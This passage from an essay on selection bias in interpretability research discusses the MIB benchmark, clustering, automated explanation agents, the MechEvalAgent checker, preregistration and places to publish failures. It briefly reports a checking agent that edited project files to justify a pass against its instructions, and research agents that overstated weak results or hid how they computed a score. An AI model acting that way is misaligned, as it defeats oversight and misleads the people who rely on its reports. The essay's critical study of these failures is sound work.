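Mueller and colleagues score a search method by building circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and measuring the faithfulness of each. The score is the area between the resulting curve and perfect faithfulness, so zero is best. Ranking the connections at random gives about 0.7. The table shows the best score any method achieved in two of the models.

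| Task | Status when chosen | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Well studied | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Arithmetic | Well studied | Not tested | 0.00 |
| Multiple choice about colours | Little studied | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Science questions, easy | Unstudied | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Science questions, hard | Unstudied | Not tested | 0.18 |

The methods did worse on the unfamiliar tasks in Llama, though still far better than chance, while in Gemma there was hardly any difference. Years of tuning methods on familiar tasks may explain part of the gap in Llama, but the tasks also differ in other ways. The benchmark has 40,000 examples of indirect objects and only 260 colour questions, and the science questions require knowledge that the other tasks don't. A score near zero doesn't guarantee a small circuit, because nine-tenths of the range over which the area is calculated covers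 circuits with more than a tenth of the connections.

The choice of model limits which behaviours a researcher can analyse. GPT-2 small got 92% of the indirect objects right, but only 6% of the questions about colours and 3% of the science questions. A researcher committed to GPT-2 small could not have analysed either of these new tasks.

The benchmark's second part tests explanations. Researchers guess an intermediate quantity that the model might compute, look for features that represent it, and swap those features between prompts to see whether the answer changes as expected. For multiple choice, they guessed that the model first computes the position of the right option. For addition, they guessed that it computes whether to carry a one, as people do on paper.

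Researchers had studied arithmetic for years, but the obvious hypothesis about it did worse here than those for the other tasks. At the best layer in Llama, the answer changed as predicted in 93% of cases for the questions about colours and 84% for the easy science questions, but in only 66% for carrying. In Gemma, the results for carrying were no better than chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no variable for carrying, which would fit the accounts of arithmetic as a bag of heuristics or as addition on a spiral. The percentages cover only prompts that the model answered correctly, because the researchers removed the rest.

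MIB takes little effort to use once someone has built it, and it makes comparisons between methods fairer. But people chose all four tasks, and each has a short answer that is easy to score, so its scores can't be used to estimate how a method would do on a model's behaviour in general.

### Behaviours found by clustering

An algorithm can also propose the behaviours to study, as Eric Michaud and colleagues showed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). For each of many tokens in ordinary text, they calculated how a small change to each model weight would affect the model's prediction of that token. If the results for two tokens are similar, the model probably uses the same parts to predict both, so an algorithm can group such tokens and treat each group as a behaviour. Some groups match a recognisable category, such as continuing a numbered list, but others don't.

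Samuel Marks and colleagues extended the idea in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) by automatically producing circuits for thousands of such groups, but they discuss only a few in detail. Clustering therefore moves the selection to a later stage, when people choose which circuits to read and show rather than which behaviour to study.

This is still an improvement, because the total number of circuits is known. A team could draw 50 of the circuits at random, try to explain each one, and test the explanations on new text. But the sample would leave out whatever the algorithm excluded. For instance, Michaud and colleagues clustered only tokens that the model predicted with high confidence, and those may be easier to explain than the rest.

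### Agents that explain components

Explaining 50 circuits by hand would take a long time, which is one reason to automate the work. An agent also doesn't get bored or need to publish, and a lab can save every hypothesis the agent forms and every experiment it runs. Few human projects leave such a complete record of what the researcher tried. In the study by Haklay and colleagues, the agent called its tools 6,382 times, an average of about 14 calls for each component it analysed.

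The agent's experiments did not clearly improve its explanations. Haklay and colleagues compared the agent with a simpler system, in which the same language model received a fixed set of experimental results and wrote its explanation in one pass. The two performed about equally well when graded against the published analyses.

That grade is hard to interpret because other labels in the published analyses are doubtful too, besides "previous token head". In another task, Llama 7B keeps track of which object is in which box. The published analysis labels a large group of heads as fetching the contents of the right box, but both automated systems found several that did not do so consistently. An agent therefore loses marks for describing one of those heads correctly.

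An agent can also score points without doing any research. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind the agent, about the indirect-object circuit, it listed individual heads and their roles from memory. GPT-5, which graded the explanations, also showed signs of recalling the circuit. For the task with the boxes, Claude guessed an algorithm close to the published one before running any experiments. Researchers have explained so few behaviours that a guess based on published work has a good chance of being right.

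The researchers mixed the agent's experimental results with scrambled ones to find out how much it relied on memory. Its explanations got much worse when more than 70% of the results were scrambled, so it was using the evidence. With less scrambling, the explanations hardly changed, which could mean that the agent worked out the answer despite the noise or that it remembered it.

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no published explanation. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. A good grouping therefore puts two heads in the same group if they are interchangeable and in different groups if they are not. On a scale from −1 to 1, human groupings for five published circuits scored between 0.02 and 0.21, while random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18. The human groupings clearly contain information, but their low scores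 suggest that the groups are not very distinct.

Researchers could apply this test to behaviours that nobody has explained, which would make up most of a random sample. However, it checks only whether an agent has grouped the right heads together. The agent's descriptions of the groups could all be wrong, so they would need a separate test, such as predicting how each head will respond to new prompts.

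### Agents that check research

Other agents could help at the write-up stage by checking finished work. *The Story is Not the Science* describes MechEvalAgent, which reads an interpretability project's report, runs its code and tries to reproduce its results. The researchers tried it on 30 projects. Agents produced 20 of these, with 10 replicating published work and 10 addressing open questions, and people wrote the other 10.

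MechEvalAgent found at least one reproducibility problem in 93% of the projects and at least one mismatch between claims and evidence in 80%. These rates make the projects look worse than they were, because a project counted as failing a check if it failed in any of three runs, and the problems included missing software packages as well as wrong conclusions.

Human experts using the same checklists found 87 failures. The agent caught 67 of them and reported 51 that the experts had missed. The experts took 2.2 hours per project on average, while the agent usually took less than 30 minutes on projects done by an agent and about an hour on projects done by a person. Only one expert examined each project, and all three experts co-wrote the paper, so the comparison warrants some caution.

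Some of the problems directly involve selection. In one replication of the indirect-object circuit, the research agent concluded that its results strongly supported the hypothesis, although its circuit had kept −4.2% of the model's performance. In a project on unanswerable questions, ablating the circuit did only 0.73 times as much damage as a random ablation. An agent that replicated the work on acronyms calculated one of its scores from the first 20 examples without disclosing that it had done so.

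Automation won't produce an accurate count of failures if agents write their own summaries. A lab would have to keep the raw logs and judge success by a test that the agents can't change. The checking agent also needs supervision because in early runs it sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, even though its instructions forbade this.

A checker of this kind can make the published successes more reliable, but it can't detect projects that researchers abandoned without a report, so the total number of attempted analyses remains unknown.

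### Counting attempts

The easiest remedy is for researchers to count their attempts. A paper could report, for example, that the researchers considered twelve behaviours, began work on five and explained two, and give the number of prompts and combinations of settings they tried. Anthropic gives a success rate of about a quarter without the total number of attempts.

Counts of attempted behaviours take only a sentence or two to report, but they depend on memory and on what each team considers an attempt. A researcher who spent an afternoon on a behaviour and found nothing may not remember it as a failure. The counts would be more reliable if teams listed each behaviour when they ran the first experiment on it.

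In their dead salmon paper, Méloux and colleagues recommend a broader routine in which researchers declare the task, report how uncertain the explanation is, and run a null test. These steps would improve each published result, but readers would still need a count of the tasks that did not lead to a publication.

### Registering the task in advance

Registration makes the count harder to forget or adjust. Before starting, researchers record what they will study and what they will treat as success, and others can later see the entry and its date. Some psychology journals go further with Registered Reports, in which they review the question and method before the results exist and agree to publish whatever the researchers find.

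*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a comparison by Anne Scheel and colleagues, who found positive results in 96% of 152 standard psychology papers but only 44% of 71 Registered Reports. If unpublished failures explained the whole difference, a positive result would have to be about 30 times as likely to be published as a negative one. Andrews and Kasy estimated a similar ratio from replications in economics and psychology.

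Selective publication probably doesn't explain the whole gap between Registered Reports and standard papers. Researchers may choose Registered Reports for hypotheses they doubt, and the format also makes it harder to try several analyses and keep the best. Even so, the gap is so large that registration would probably change a field's published record.

A useful entry for a circuit analysis could be short:

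1. The behaviour, and the rule that selected it.
2. The model and the prompts, with some prompts set aside for the final test.
3. The standard for success, such as a minimum faithfulness under a named ablation and correct predictions about how the main components will respond to new prompts.
4. A time limit, after which the attempt counts as a failure.

Without the time limit, a researcher could leave a stalled project open for years and never record a failure.

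The entry fixes only the task and the standard for success, so researchers can explore freely on the prompts they haven't set aside. They need this freedom because exploratory research is hard to specify in advance. Nobody can list the experiments they will need to understand a head before they know what it attends to, and Wang and colleagues were right to change their ablation when they noticed that it leaked information. If researchers discover that the standard was a mistake, they can change it and record the reason.

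A bigger weakness is that researchers can explore before they register. Someone who privately tries five behaviours and registers only the one that works will have no failures on record. Drawing the behaviour at random after registration would prevent this, because nobody would know in advance which one to try. Registration and random sampling therefore work better together.

### Reporting stability

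Registration doesn't show how much a circuit depends on the particular prompts used to find it. In their study of circuit stability, Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely repeat the search on resampled prompts and report how much the circuits overlap and how much their error rates vary. They also recommend that researchers justify their settings and check how stable a circuit is when random noise is added to the model's input.

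The compute needed to repeat a search depends on the search method. ACDC tests about 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small one by one, so 100 repeats would need roughly 3.2 million tests. Edge attribution patching would need only 200 forward passes and 100 backward passes for each batch of prompts. A team that saves the scores for each prompt can resample those scores without running the model again, though it still has to run the resulting circuits to measure their errors.

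Reporting how stable a circuit is across prompts and settings addresses the bias from choosing them selectively. It would also provide some of the information about precision needed to correct statistically for publication bias. But it doesn't address the choice of circuit, since a team can report excellent stability for a circuit it chose because it was easy to find.

### Places to publish failures

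Failures reported in blog posts and podcasts are easy to miss. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shared platform for results that don't fit into papers, including replications, partial results and negative results. Others could comment at any time or continue an abandoned project. The platform would record who contributed what, so researchers could get credit for failed attempts.

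The community would use these results to develop guidelines. To counter cherry-picking, for example, Lan and colleagues suggest that researchers evaluate a method on random or complete slices of data and report the negative cases. They expect some people to object that standards will restrict creative work, and reply that the guidelines should be minimal and open to revision. They point to biology, where a 2001 standard set out the minimum researchers should report about experiments measuring gene activity.

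The platform had no community of users when it was proposed, and the plan was to test the idea through surveys and workshops. According to the proposal, no system for auditing interpretability research is yet both widely accepted and consistently enforced. Some parts of such a system exist. Second Look Research replicates work on interpretability and AI safety, and an open project called ARBOR lets people share partial results about reasoning models. There are also general journals for reproductions and for negative results.

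NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference that publishes many interpretability papers, asks authors for some information about unreported work. In its checklist guidance, it asks whether the whole project used more computing than the reported experiments, for example because some experiments failed. However, authors can answer with a total amount of computing without saying how many behaviours they gave up on analysing.

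Lee sorts failures into three types: a flawed method, a sound experiment with a negative result, and cases where nobody can tell which of these happened. Lee thinks sound negative results are almost always informative, whereas flawed methods are worth reporting only if the mistake is common. Publishing many careless reports could even be worse than the current lack of reporting.

Most failed circuit searches, including Tan's search for refusal in Gemma-2b, are ambiguous. Readers learn little from a report like Tan's about how the model refuses requests, but the failure is still worth recording because unexplained failures count as much as explained ones in a success rate. One line in a register is enough for this.

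Researchers could also make failures easier to diagnose by running the same search on a network whose circuit they already know, such as the compiled transformers that Miller and colleagues used. If the search fails there too, the method is probably at fault. If it succeeds, a coding mistake is less likely, though the method could still be unsuitable for a large language model.

Lee argues that language models have made reports of failures more valuable, because a model can search thousands of reports that no person would have time to read. The argument is plausible, but Lee offers no data for it, only proposed experiments to test it. Lee also concedes that researchers will have little reason to report failures unless hiring and promotion committees credit them for it.

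Funders and employers could change reporting practices faster than journals could. Just as the FDA requires drug companies to report their trials, a funder could require researchers to register each behaviour they study under a grant, and an AI company could require the same of its own interpretability team.
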